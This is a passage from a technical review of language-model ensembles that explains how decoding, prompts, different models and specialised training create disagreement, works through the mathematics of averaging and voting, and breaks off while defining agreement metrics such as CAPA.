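# What makes ensembles of language models disagree usefully: decoding, prompts, architecture and training compared

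## What an ensemble of language models is and how its members can differ

An ensemble of language models is a system that gives the same task to several language-model components and combines their outputs into one answer. Each component, called a *member*, is a model together with its prompt and sampling settings. The *aggregator* is the rule or model that combines the outputs, and it can be as simple as a majority vote. Researchers built ensembles of classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, well before large language models existed. Then as now, the motive was that members may make different mistakes, and combining their outputs can cancel some of those mistakes. How many cancel depends on how the members differ. They can differ in their random draws, instructions, underlying model or further training.

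### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the text "So long and thanks for". In a toy vocabulary of four words, the network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. The same process produces answers to questions. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

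Picking the next token is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model given the same text produces the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the toy model might continue with "all" in one run and "the" in another. Because every later token depends on the earlier ones, one early difference can lead the same model to very different texts, and even different answers, for the same question.

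Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. The network first computes a raw score u for each token, and the software divides the scores by the temperature τ before converting them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

A temperature of 1 gives the figures above. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked figure, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is nearly greedy. At a temperature of 10, the four words have almost equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. Flattening the distribution makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones, which limits how high the temperature can usefully go. When *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tried a temperature of 2.0 for generating ideas, the output was frequently too garbled to categorise. Its appendix notes that gpt-5.6-sol,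 a reasoning model from OpenAI, exposes no temperature setting, so anyone building an ensemble on such a model has to accept the randomness the provider has set.

The prompt is the text that the network starts from. Most deployed models also have a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the developer places before the user's text to set the model's task, tone and limits. A *persona* is a role or identity assigned in the prompt, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer". Prompting changes only the text that the network processes and the resulting activity in the network, not the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Two personas on one model therefore draw on the same learned material, including anything the model learned wrongly.

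Training changes the weights. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token across billions of tokens of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the weights after each error. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more selective dataset. Jurafsky and Martin describe three further stages for modern models: supervised fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses, training towards responses that people or another model rated as better, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Someone with access to the weights can then fine-tune the finished model again, for example on contracts, medical notes or Python code.

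### Four sources of difference

Decoding is the easiest source of differences between members. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) had models write book reviews from one plain instruction, first at a temperature of 0.7 and then at 1.5. Within each setting, reviews of the same book by the same model differ only because sampling is random. An ensemble like this, whose members share a model and prompt, is *homogeneous*, while one whose members differ in model, prompt or training is *heterogeneous*.

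Members can also differ in their prompts. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of how varied the opinions of simulated people are, used personas with several levels of detail. The least detailed was a single sentence describing an occupation. Personas can also be used for tasks with right answers. For example, two members with identical weights can be prompted to read a contract, one as a tax lawyer and the other as an auditor.

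Members can also be different models. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) used a pool of 18 openly available models from four families (Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Gemma), ranging from 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists architecture, size, tokenisation, training data and training method as reasons why such models' responses differ. Replacing a Llama model with a Qwen model changes the network's design, the training data and the developer's methods all at once, so nobody can tell from the swap alone which of them mattered. People often group these differences under "architecture", though the term strictly means the design of the network.

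The last source is specialised training, which produces a *specialised member*, a model whose weights have been trained further on particular data, tasks or roles. One example is a base model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights, attached to it. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes systems that keep a library of adapters, trained for different tasks, on one shared base and retrieve or blend them to suit each query. The same library would serve as an ensemble if each adapted version answered the query separately and an aggregator combined the answers.

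In practice the sources overlap. Specialised members usually sample their tokens too, and different models nearly always come from different training. The four sources can be ranked by depth, from random draws as the most superficial difference to weights as the most fundamental. Deeper differences may help more, but that needs to be tested. Two adapters on one base model could easily share more mistakes than two models from separate developers.

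### Routing and mixtures of experts

Several related techniques also involve more than one model. A router sends each query to one model, which answers alone. Moslem and Kelleher discuss routing alongside cascading, in which a small model answers first and a larger one takes over only if that answer looks inadequate. Chen and colleagues count both as forms of ensembling and call routing "ensemble before inference". The narrower sense, in which several members answer and an aggregator combines their answers, is better for studying disagreement, because a router that chooses before any model has answered has no answers to compare. Routing still benefits from models having different strengths, provided the router can predict from the query alone which strength is needed.

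The boundary between ensembling and routing is less sharp when models are combined token by token, because routing each token to a randomly chosen model can produce the same output distribution as a full ensemble. One established method runs all the models at each step, averages their probabilities for the next token and picks from the average. *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026) instead proposes choosing one model at random at each step and generating the next token from that model alone. The two procedures are equivalent when the first one samples from its average. With K equally weighted models, picking a model and then sampling from it produces a token w with probability (1/K) Σₖ pₖ(w), which is the averaged probability. The random version ran 1.78 to 2.68 times faster because only one model has to run at each step.

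Despite its name, a mixture-of-experts model counts as one member of an ensemble. It is a single network in which some layers contain several parallel blocks, the "experts", and a gating function decides which of them process each token. The network returns one probability distribution, not a separate answer from each block. Ashiga, Jie and colleagues (2025) list the design as an ensemble method in *Ensemble Learning for Large Language Models in Text and Code Generation*, but add that it is, strictly speaking, a type of transformer (the standard network design for language models) that can itself be a component of an ensemble. A merged model, made by averaging the weights of several trained models into one, also counts as one member.

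### Three members and ten questions

Suppose three members answer the same ten yes-or-no questions, each gets six right, and the majority decides. The vote is right exactly when at least two members are right, because members that get a question wrong all give the same wrong answer. In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues listed all 28 ways the right and wrong answers can be distributed among three classifiers in this case. The table shows four of them, and its last column counts the questions that at least one member got right.

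| Arrangement | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority vote | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical members | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | **6** | 6 |
| Best for the vote | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 | **9** | 9 |
| Worst for the vote | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | **4** | 10 |
| A middling case | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | **8** | 8 |

In every row, the three members make four errors each, twelve in total. In the best arrangement, nine of those errors fall on nine separate questions, where the other two members outvote them. The remaining three fall on the tenth question, and the ensemble had to lose at least one question because there are more errors than questions. In the worst arrangement, the errors fall in pairs on six questions, and each pair outvotes the one member that was right. All three members are right on the other four questions, where two correct votes would have been enough.

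An ensemble's *lift* is its accuracy minus that of its best single member. Lift ranges from minus 20 percentage points in the worst arrangement to 30 in the best. An ensemble of identical members has no lift because they all give the same answer.

The amount of disagreement does not determine how well the vote does either. In each of the last two rows, any two members give different answers on exactly four of the ten questions, yet the vote scores 4 in one and 8 in the other. Kuncheva and colleagues found that arrangements in which members tend to err on different questions do better on average, but the results vary a lot. In 12 of the 28 arrangements the vote beat 64.8%, the accuracy to expect from three members whose errors are independent. In 11 it stayed at 60%, and in the other 5 it fell below 60%. These counts do not give the odds that a vote will help, because nobody knows in advance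 which arrangements real members will produce.

The last column, expressed as a share of all questions, is the *oracle accuracy*, the ceiling for any aggregator that selects one member's answer. The arrangement in which voting does badly has the highest ceiling of the four, because some member is right on every question and a perfect selector would score 10. Since disagreement can be harmful under one aggregator and valuable under another, *useful disagreement* is defined here for a particular aggregator, as disagreement that lets that aggregator beat the best single member.

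Real ensembles leave much of this potential unused. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) compared ways of combining models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The most accurate single-round method, which sums the members' log-probabilities for each option, averaged 80.31%, against an oracle accuracy of 92.93%. For models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, the figures were 86.67% and 95.40%. Some of that gap is probably out of reach for any aggregator, because a member that guesses will sometimes pick the right option, and oracle accuracy counts that question as correct. Disagreement can also be noise. *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, by Zeng, Yu and colleagues, partly attributes ensemble failures to severe disagreement in token predictions and identifies mismatched tokenisation as a common source of misleading signals. Two models that split the same word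 into different tokens will seem to disagree about the next token even when they agree about the answer.

We need to establish whether each of the four sources produces disagreement that an aggregator can turn into better answers. It is harder to establish whether the gain needs that disagreement at all. A vote needs some disagreement, because it cannot beat members that never differ, as the first row of the table shows. But random sampling from a single good model also makes answers differ, and it may supply all the variation a vote can use. In that case, assigned roles, mixed models and specialised training would accompany the gain without causing it. An aggregator that writes a new answer may not need disagreement, since a capable enough model could improve on three identical drafts.

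## When disagreement reduces error

The effect of disagreement depends on whether the aggregator averages numbers or counts votes. When members forecast a quantity, such as the probability of an event, and the aggregator averages their forecasts, more disagreement at the same individual accuracy always means lower squared error. When the aggregator counts votes, more disagreement doesn't always reduce error, because it removes errors on some questions and adds them on others. Nobody can tell which questions are which without knowing the right answers.

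### Averaging forecasts

Suppose N members each forecast a number. Let fᵢ be the forecast of member i, f̄ the average forecast and y the true value. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, showed that

(f̄ − y)² = (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − y)² − (1/N) Σᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)²

The left side is the ensemble's squared error. The right side is the members' mean squared error minus the spread of their forecasts around their own average, which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. To prove the identity, we can write each member's error as its difference from the average plus the average's difference from the truth: fᵢ − y = (fᵢ − f̄) + (f̄ − y). When we square both sides and average over the members, the cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The members' mean squared error therefore equals the spread plus the ensemble's squared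 error. The identity also holds for a weighted average if the weights are positive and sum to one.

For example, two members forecast an event that then happens, so y = 1. One gives it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so the average is 0.7. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. Each forecast is 0.2 from the average, so the spread is 0.2² = 0.04. The ensemble's squared error is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the members' mean squared error minus the spread (0.13 − 0.04).

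The ensemble beats the average member here, but not the best one, whose error is 0.01. It can't beat the best member on a single yes-or-no event, because the truth is 0 or 1 and the average of two forecasts is never closer to it than the better forecast. An average can beat its best member only over several questions, when different members are closer on different questions. Suppose a second event also happens and the two members swap forecasts. Each now has a mean squared error of 0.13 over the two events, and the ensemble, still at 0.09, beats both. If the members instead repeat their original forecasts, the first has a mean error of 0.01 and the ensemble, again at 0.09, does much worse. The spread is 0.04 in both cases. The average beats the best member only if the spread is larger than the difference between the mean member error and the best member's error.

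Anyone can compute the spread without knowing the true value. Since the ensemble's error cannot be negative, the mean member error is at least as large as the spread. Wide disagreement on a question therefore proves that the members are, on average, far from the true value. Agreement doesn't prove that they are close to it, because they may all share the same wrong forecast.

Krogh and Vedelsby concluded that designers should want their networks to disagree, provided that the individual errors do not grow. Their experiment suggests that this condition is hard to meet. They trained five small neural networks to approximate a square wave from 200 examples, and made the networks differ by withholding a different set of examples from each. Withholding 40 examples per network gave the same ensemble error as withholding none, and in other set-ups withholding examples sometimes lowered the error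 and sometimes raised it. By the identity, equal ensemble errors mean that any extra spread came with an equal rise in the members' own errors.

### Other measures of error

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) extended the identity from squared error to Bregman divergences, a family of error measures that includes cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that a member gave to the right answer. Each measure needs its own kind of average. For cross-entropy this is the normalised geometric mean, which is found for N members by multiplying their probabilities for each answer, taking the Nth root, and rescaling the results to add up to one. Summing log-probabilities, the most accurate single-round method in *RE-PRESENT*, picks the same option as this average.

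If two models forecast 0.9 and 0.5 for an event, the normalized geometric mean is 0.75, and the ensemble's cross-entropy is 0.11 below the members' mean whether or not the event happens. The ordinary average is 0.70. Wood and colleagues prove that its cross-entropy can never be above the members' mean, but the gain here is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.29 if it does not, so the forecasts alone don't determine how much the disagreement reduces error.

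In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) took the ordinary average of five models' probability forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting tournament. The scoring was logarithmic, with 0 points for a 50% forecast and 100 for perfect foresight. They then tried all 101 ways to divide five forecasts among the models with at most three from any one. The best division took two from a version of gpt-oss-120b fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model individually, yet leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points, even with the best available replacements. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, whose forecasts were very similar, lowered it by less than 0.1 points.

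Those results fit the idea behind the identity, because the models were close in accuracy and which ones were worth adding depended on how their forecasts differed. They are weak evidence for the size of the effect, since Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the divisions on the same 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals. In their appendix, they also treat the spread formula as valid for their score. For an ordinary average, only the guarantee of doing at least as well as the average member holds for that score.

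Wood and colleagues go further and separate the members' errors into two parts. Bias is the error of a member's typical prediction, and variance is the added error from random variation around it. Leaving aside noise in the data that no predictor could remove,

expected ensemble error = average bias + average variance − diversity

where diversity is the expected spread. The formula explains why making members as different as possible is a poor goal: most ways of increasing diversity also change the bias and variance. When Wood and colleagues trained ensembles to recognise handwritten digits, networks with 20 hidden units were more diverse than networks with 100. The ensemble of larger networks was still more accurate, because its members had less bias and less variance.

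If all the members come from one model family and differ only by chance, averaging them can reduce variance but leaves bias unchanged, so diversity cannot exceed their average variance. One of Wood and colleagues' ensembles, 30 unrestricted decision trees predicting Californian house prices, had an error of 0.30, of which average bias accounted for about 0.28.

Averaging repeated samples from one language model does not remove the model's bias. If its forecasts for an event that happens scatter around 0.6, the average of a thousand samples is still about 0.6, with a squared error of about 0.16. Adding a second model with a different typical forecast can bring the ensemble's bias below the average of the two models' biases, though it may still be higher than the better model's bias.

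### Counting votes

The classical result about voting is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number of members answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the number of members grows. If p is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches zero.

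The majority of three members is right when all three are right, with probability p³, or when exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.6 the sum is 64.8%, the figure for independent members in the ten-question example above. With twenty-five such members, the majority is right 84.6% of the time. At p = 0.4, the majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

Voting can work with less accurate models on multiple-choice questions. If wrong votes spread evenly over the other options, the right answer leads a large vote whenever p, the chance that each vote is correct, is above 1/K, where K is the number of options. With four options, that threshold is 25%. If wrong votes instead concentrate on one tempting answer, it can get more votes than the right one.

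Independence is the assumption that usually fails, and when it does, much depends on where the disagreement falls. Gavin Brown and Ludmila Kuncheva found an exact formula for yes-or-no questions, which Wood and colleagues restate. Let D be the share of members that vote against the majority. Then

vote's error = mean member error − D, if the majority is right
vote's error = mean member error + D, if the majority is wrong

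Brown and Kuncheva call D, the fraction of members that disagree with the majority, good diversity when the majority is right and bad diversity when it is wrong. With three members and one dissenter, D is one third. If the dissenter is wrong, the mean member error is one third, and subtracting D gives a vote error of zero. If the dissenter is right, the mean member error is two thirds, and adding D gives a vote error of one.

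The formula explains why two rows of the ten-question table have the same amount of disagreement but vote scores of 4 and 8. In both rows, the mean member error is 0.4 and one member dissents on six questions, so D averages 0.2. In the row where the vote scored 8, every dissenter was wrong, and the vote's error fell to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. In the row where it scored 4, every dissenter was right, and the vote's error rose to 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

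Wood and colleagues prove that when an answer counts only as right or wrong, the difference between the average member's error and the ensemble's must depend on the correct answer, whatever rule combines the votes. No formula can therefore calculate that difference without the correct answers. This fits the doubts Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003) raised in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* about using diversity measures to build real ensembles.

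### Correlation and the effective number of members

A common way to express the cost of correlation is to convert an ensemble of correlated members into a smaller number of independent ones. Suppose N members' outputs all have variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

Independent members would achieve σ²/N. Setting the variance of the correlated average equal to σ² divided by the effective number of members gives

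effective number of members = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The effective number of independent members in an ensemble of N is N when there is no correlation and 1 when correlation is perfect. For any positive correlation ρ, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, averaging a thousand members reduces variance no more than averaging two independent ones.

The formula is sound for averages, though it covers only random variation, not bias. It can mislead when people use it to describe votes. In the two rows of the ten-question table with votes of 4 and 8, each pair of members has an error correlation of one sixth, so both ensembles have an effective number of 2.25. Yet the first vote scores 20 points below its members, while the second scores 20 points above.

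This problem arises just as easily from the most ordinary cause of correlation, that some questions are harder than others, though small hand-made tables might exaggerate it. Suppose two members answer each question independently and have the same probability p(x) of answering question x correctly. Repeated samples from one language model meet these conditions exactly, because every draw starts from the same prompt and uses fresh randomness.

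The chance that both are right on question x is p(x)². Averaged over all questions, that equals p̄² + Var(p(x)), where p̄ is the members' average accuracy. Independence across the whole set of questions would require p̄². The surplus, Var(p(x)), is the covariance between the members' scores (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Each score has a variance of p̄(1 − p̄), and dividing one by the other gives

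ρ = Var(p(x)) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

Suppose ensemble members answer without influencing one another, and each has a 0.9 chance of being right on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other half. Their average accuracy, p̄, is 0.6. The variance of p(x) is 0.3² = 0.09, and p̄(1 − p̄) is 0.24, so the correlation between their errors is ρ = 0.09/0.24 = 0.375.

A second ensemble can have the same accuracy and the same error correlation, 0.375, for a different reason. Its members all give one shared answer on 37.5% of questions and answer independently on the rest, with a 60% chance of being right in either case. The table compares how well a majority vote does on yes-or-no questions in each of these ensembles and in one whose members are fully independent.

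| Members | Effective number at ρ = 0.375 | Independent members | Shared answers on some questions | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 1.71 | 64.8% | 63.0% | 59.4% |
| 5 | 2.00 | 68.3% | 65.2% | 57.7% |
| 25 | 2.50 | 84.6% | 75.4% | 50.9% |
| Unlimited | 2.67 | 100% | 85.0% | 50.0% |

With shared answers, the vote improves more slowly than it would with independent members, much as the falling effective number suggests. With shared difficulty, each added pair of members makes the vote less accurate. Adding members raises the vote's chance of being right from 0.9 to nearly 1 on the easy half of the questions, but lowers it from 0.3 to nearly 0 on the hard half. The loss is larger than the gain, so overall accuracy falls toward 50%.

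Sampling one model more often cannot fix this, but adding a different model might. Suppose a second model is also 60% accurate, but has a 0.3 chance of being right on the questions where the first has 0.9, and a 0.9 chance where the first has 0.3. If the ensemble takes half its samples from each, the average chance of a right vote is 0.6 on every question. A large enough vote would get them all right, while a large vote from either model alone would get half of them. No real pair of models is matched this well, and a second model can also make the ensemble worse on some questions. If its chance were 0.05 where the first model's is 0.9, the average would be 0.475, and a large vote would get wrong a question that the first model nearly always gets right.

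### Independently written programs

The shared-difficulty calculation comes from software engineering. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write programs from the same specification and letting the programs vote on each output. The method depended on the programs failing on different inputs. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modelled these failures by giving each input its own probability of making a randomly chosen program fail. The programs in their model are written entirely independently, but they still fail together more often than you would expect from their overall failure rates, unless every input is equally difficult.

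In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but several of them failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption.

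Two companies can train language models without any contact and still produce ensemble members that fail on the same questions, simply because those questions are hard. Shared training data would add to the correlation. Correlated errors therefore do not show that one model descends from another or that they learned from the same text.

### Adding a weaker model to a stronger one

The smallest heterogeneous ensemble has two members, usually of unequal accuracy, and the practical choice is whether to add the weaker one at all. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, works out when this pays. Let the stronger model have accuracy p and the weaker one accuracy q. Every question falls into one of four groups:

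- both models are right, on a share c of the questions;
- only the stronger is right, on a share d (the *damage questions*);
- only the weaker is right, on a share r (the *rescue questions*);
- both are wrong, on a share z.

The stronger model is right on the shares c and d, so p = c + d. The weaker one is right on c and r, so q = c + r. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives p − q = d − r. With Δ for the accuracy gap p − q,

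d = r + Δ

When a weaker model joins a stronger one, it can do damage on questions that only the stronger model gets right and can rescue questions that only the weaker model gets right. The opportunities for damage always outnumber those for rescue, and the difference, as a share of all questions, equals the accuracy gap. If a model with 60% accuracy joins one with 70% and can rescue 8% of the questions, it can do damage on 18%.

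The share of rescue questions depends on how strongly the models' successes overlap. If they were independent, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on a share q(1 − p) of the questions. The actual overlap sets the error correlation between the models, which for right-or-wrong scores is

φ = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

The models cannot both be right more often than the weaker one is, so c is at most q, and replacing c by q in the formula gives the highest correlation that the two accuracies allow. Dividing the actual correlation by this maximum gives the *accuracy-adjusted correlation*. The square roots cancel:

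φadj = (c − pq) / (q(1 − p))

Subtracting this from 1 leaves (q − c) / (q(1 − p)). Since q − c is the share of rescue questions,

r = q(1 − p)(1 − φadj)

At φadj = 0 there are as many rescue questions as independence would produce, at 0.5 there are half as many, and at 1 there are none. In Ali's data, Gemma-4-31B scored 69.0% on one benchmark and Qwen3.6-27B scored 67.9%, with an adjusted correlation of 0.66. The share of rescue questions, which Gemma gets wrong and Qwen gets right, is therefore r = 0.679 × 0.310 × 0.34, or about 7.2%. The share of damage questions, which Gemma gets right and Qwen gets wrong, is about 8.3%.

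### How many rescues a vote converts

A vote does not convert all of these opportunities. Ali sampled each model 24 times per question and took its modal answer, the one it gives most often, as its own answer. The ensemble pooled the votes of both models. On a rescue question, the pooled vote is right only if the weaker model's votes for the correct answer outweigh the stronger model's mistake. Let α be the share of rescue questions that the pooled vote gets right, and γ the share of damage questions that it gets wrong. Then

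lift ≈ αr − γd = (α − γ)r − γΔ

The exact version has two more terms. The first covers questions that pooling gets right although both models' modal answers are wrong, which can happen when they favour different wrong answers and the right one is a close second for both. The second covers questions that pooling gets wrong although both modal answers are right. In Ali's data, each term averaged less than 0.12 percentage points on every benchmark.

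When votes were weighted 40:60 between the weaker and stronger models, the conversion rates on the largest benchmark averaged α = 0.338 for rescues and γ = 0.165 for damage. The rescue rate is about twice the damage rate, presumably because the models give right answers more consistently than wrong ones. If two equally accurate models have rescue questions on 10% of the set, they also have damage questions on 10%, and the predicted lift is 0.338 × 10 − 0.165 × 10, or about +1.7 points. If their accuracy differs by 10 points instead, damage questions double to 20% and the lift shrinks to about +0.1. This vote lowers accuracy when the gap is much wider than the share of rescue questions.

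Individual pairs differ from the averages. For Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B, the averages predict a gain of about 1.1 points, but the pair gained 1.5. The rates also change with how the votes are weighted. With equal weights on the same benchmark, they rose to about 0.47 and 0.28, so the vote corrected more wrong answers but also overturned more correct ones.

Ali tested ten open-weight models of 20 to 31 billion parameters, which form 45 pairs, on two multiple-choice benchmarks and a set of digital-forensics cases. The benchmarks required 767,520 answers. In the forensics cases, the models used tools over several steps to examine disk images and network recordings, and gave free-text answers.

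| Benchmark | Questions | Graded trials | Pairs that gained at 40:60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA sample (multiple choice) | 3,000 | 720,000 | 20 of 45 |
| GPQA Diamond (multiple choice) | 198 | 47,520 | 11 of 45 |
| Forensic investigations (tool use) | 98 | 23,520 | 7 of 45 |

On every benchmark, most pairs did worse than their stronger model, even though nearly all pairs on the multiple-choice sets had rescue questions. The largest gain on SuperGPQA, 2.7 points, came from pairing Magistral-Small with MedGemma-27B, each about 47% accurate. Together they reached about 50%, far below Gemma-4-31B alone. A large gain is therefore no reason to choose an ensemble over an available better model.

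The two most accurate models on the forensic benchmark scored 31.1% and 22.4%, a wide gap of 8.7 points, and only 2.6% of the questions were rescue questions. A vote that does any damage must therefore convert rescues at more than 4.4 times the rate at which it converts damage to gain accuracy. With 40:60 weights, the pair lost half a point. Reducing the weaker model's weight to between one-twelfth and one-sixth turned this into a gain of 1.5 points, because such a small weight cannot overrule the stronger model when its answers all agree but can break a tie among them. The gain came from only two questions. For 35 of the 45 forensic pairs, none of the weights Ali tried helped.

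These counts depend on the 40:60 weighting, which was the largest weight on Ali's grid that kept the average SuperGPQA lift above zero. Equal weights gave an average lift of −0.77 points on held-out SuperGPQA questions. Choosing a weight for each pair on a separate 40% of the questions raised the average to +0.51, so some of the harm comes from giving the weaker model too much influence. The 45 pairs also share ten models and one set of questions per benchmark, so the 20 successes are not independent.

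On the forensic tasks, Ali grouped all correct free-text answers together before counting votes, but grouped wrong answers only when their wording matched. This requires knowing the correct answers and favours them in the vote. The forensic results were poor despite this advantage.

The lift is measured against the stronger model's own 24-sample vote, so it excludes whatever that model gained from repeated sampling. For Gemma-4-31B on SuperGPQA, going from one sample to 24 added 2.9 points, about twice what Qwen3.6-27B then contributed at 40:60. The comparison also somewhat favors the pair, which had 48 samples to Gemma's 24.

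A third member gives an ensemble more chances to correct errors, but the ensemble doesn't necessarily use them. On SuperGPQA, rescue questions made up 17.2% of the set for the best trio and 10.9% for the best pair, but the trio's lift was 3.7 points, compared with 2.9 for the pair. Ali chose the weights for both on the same questions used to score them, which probably inflates both lifts. When the strongest models led the trio, the third member added almost nothing because its right answers were largely the same as the second member's.

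### What a selector needs

An aggregator that selects between the two models' answers can raise accuracy above the stronger model's by at most r. It reaches this limit by taking the weaker model's answer on every rescue question and the stronger model's answer everywhere else. Without rescue questions, no selector can beat the stronger model. At a fixed average accuracy, each extra point of gap between the two models' accuracies lowers the highest possible r by half a point.

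Rescue questions do not guarantee a gain, as most of Ali's pairs show, because the selector still has to recognise them. The limit applies only to selection, so a pooled vote can slightly exceed it by correctly answering questions that both models got wrong.

Rescue questions can also arise between two samples from the same model. For the model that has a 0.9 chance on half the questions and a 0.3 chance on the rest, the first sample is wrong and the second right on 9% of the easy questions (0.1 × 0.9) and 21% of the hard ones (0.7 × 0.3), or 15% overall. A perfect selector between the two samples would raise accuracy from 60% to 75%, while a majority vote over more samples from the same model would lower it below 60%.

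## How disagreement and convergence are measured

Two members of an ensemble can differ in whether they are right, which wrong answer they choose, how confident they are, what they write and how they process a question internally. Researchers measure each of these with separate metrics, and the same pair often looks similar on one metric and different on another. Most of the metrics are also affected by factors unrelated to how the members depend on each other, such as their accuracy or the number of answer options.

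### Right and wrong answers

When there is an answer key, the simplest metrics use the four groups of questions from the previous section. Suppose two models have accuracies of 70% and 60%, and both are right on 50% of the questions. Only the stronger model is right on 20%, only the weaker model is right on 10%, and both are wrong on 20%.

The *disagreement rate* is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right, here 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. The *double fault* is the share that both get wrong, 0.20. Both measures range from 0 to 1 and depend heavily on accuracy. Two models with independent errors have a disagreement rate of 0.50 and a double fault of 0.25 if they are each 50% accurate, but 0.18 and 0.01 if they are each 90% accurate. Switching to better models therefore lowers both numbers even if the errors are just as independent.

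Error correlation, φ, allows for the overlap that independence would produce. Independent models with these accuracies would both be right on 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 of the questions, so

φ = (0.50 − 0.42) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.40) ≈ 0.36

φ runs from −1 to 1, but only equally accurate models can reach 1. The ceiling for this pair is about 0.80. For accuracies of 0.90 and 0.50 it is 0.33, so a weaker model with no rescue questions at all, which is useless to a selector, still has a φ of only 0.33. φadj, which corrects for the ceiling, is 1 for that useless model and (0.50 − 0.42) / (0.60 × 0.30) ≈ 0.44 for the first pair. Its lower limit depends on the accuracies and can fall below −1.

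A very low φ doesn't always indicate useful disagreement. In *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the right and wrong answers of 1,348 models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. On one task, a set of 250 yes-or-no puzzles about who is lying, BgGPT got all 122 puzzles right where the answer was yes and none of the 128 where it was no. Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. The pair has a φ of −1, a φadj of −1.05 and an oracle accuracy of 100%. A program that always prints "yes" and another that always prints "no" would have the same scores as a pair, and a selector could choose between their answers only by solving the puzzles itself.

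### Choosing the same wrong answer

All of these metrics treat two wrong answers as the same result, even if the members chose different options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give a rate of 1/3 on four-option questions and 1/9 on ten-option questions.

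Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards whose questions have different numbers of options. On HELM, run by Stanford, every question has four options, chance is 1/3 and the average rate was 0.60. On the leaderboard of Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, most questions have ten options, chance is 0.127 and the average rate was 0.423. The two results are much closer, at 0.40 and 0.34, if we divide the amount by which each rate exceeds chance by the distance from chance to 1.

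Even the corrected rate assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 80% of the mistaken answers and the other two attract 10% each. When two members that err independently are both wrong, they will choose the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time, about twice the chance rate, purely because of how the question was written.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined accuracy, choice of wrong option and confidence in one metric, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

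CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that one answer drawn from each model would match. For each question it is Σ p₁(o) p₂(o), summed over the options o, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models would reach if they gave the right option the same average probabilities, p̄₁ and p̄₂, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

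chance agreement = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

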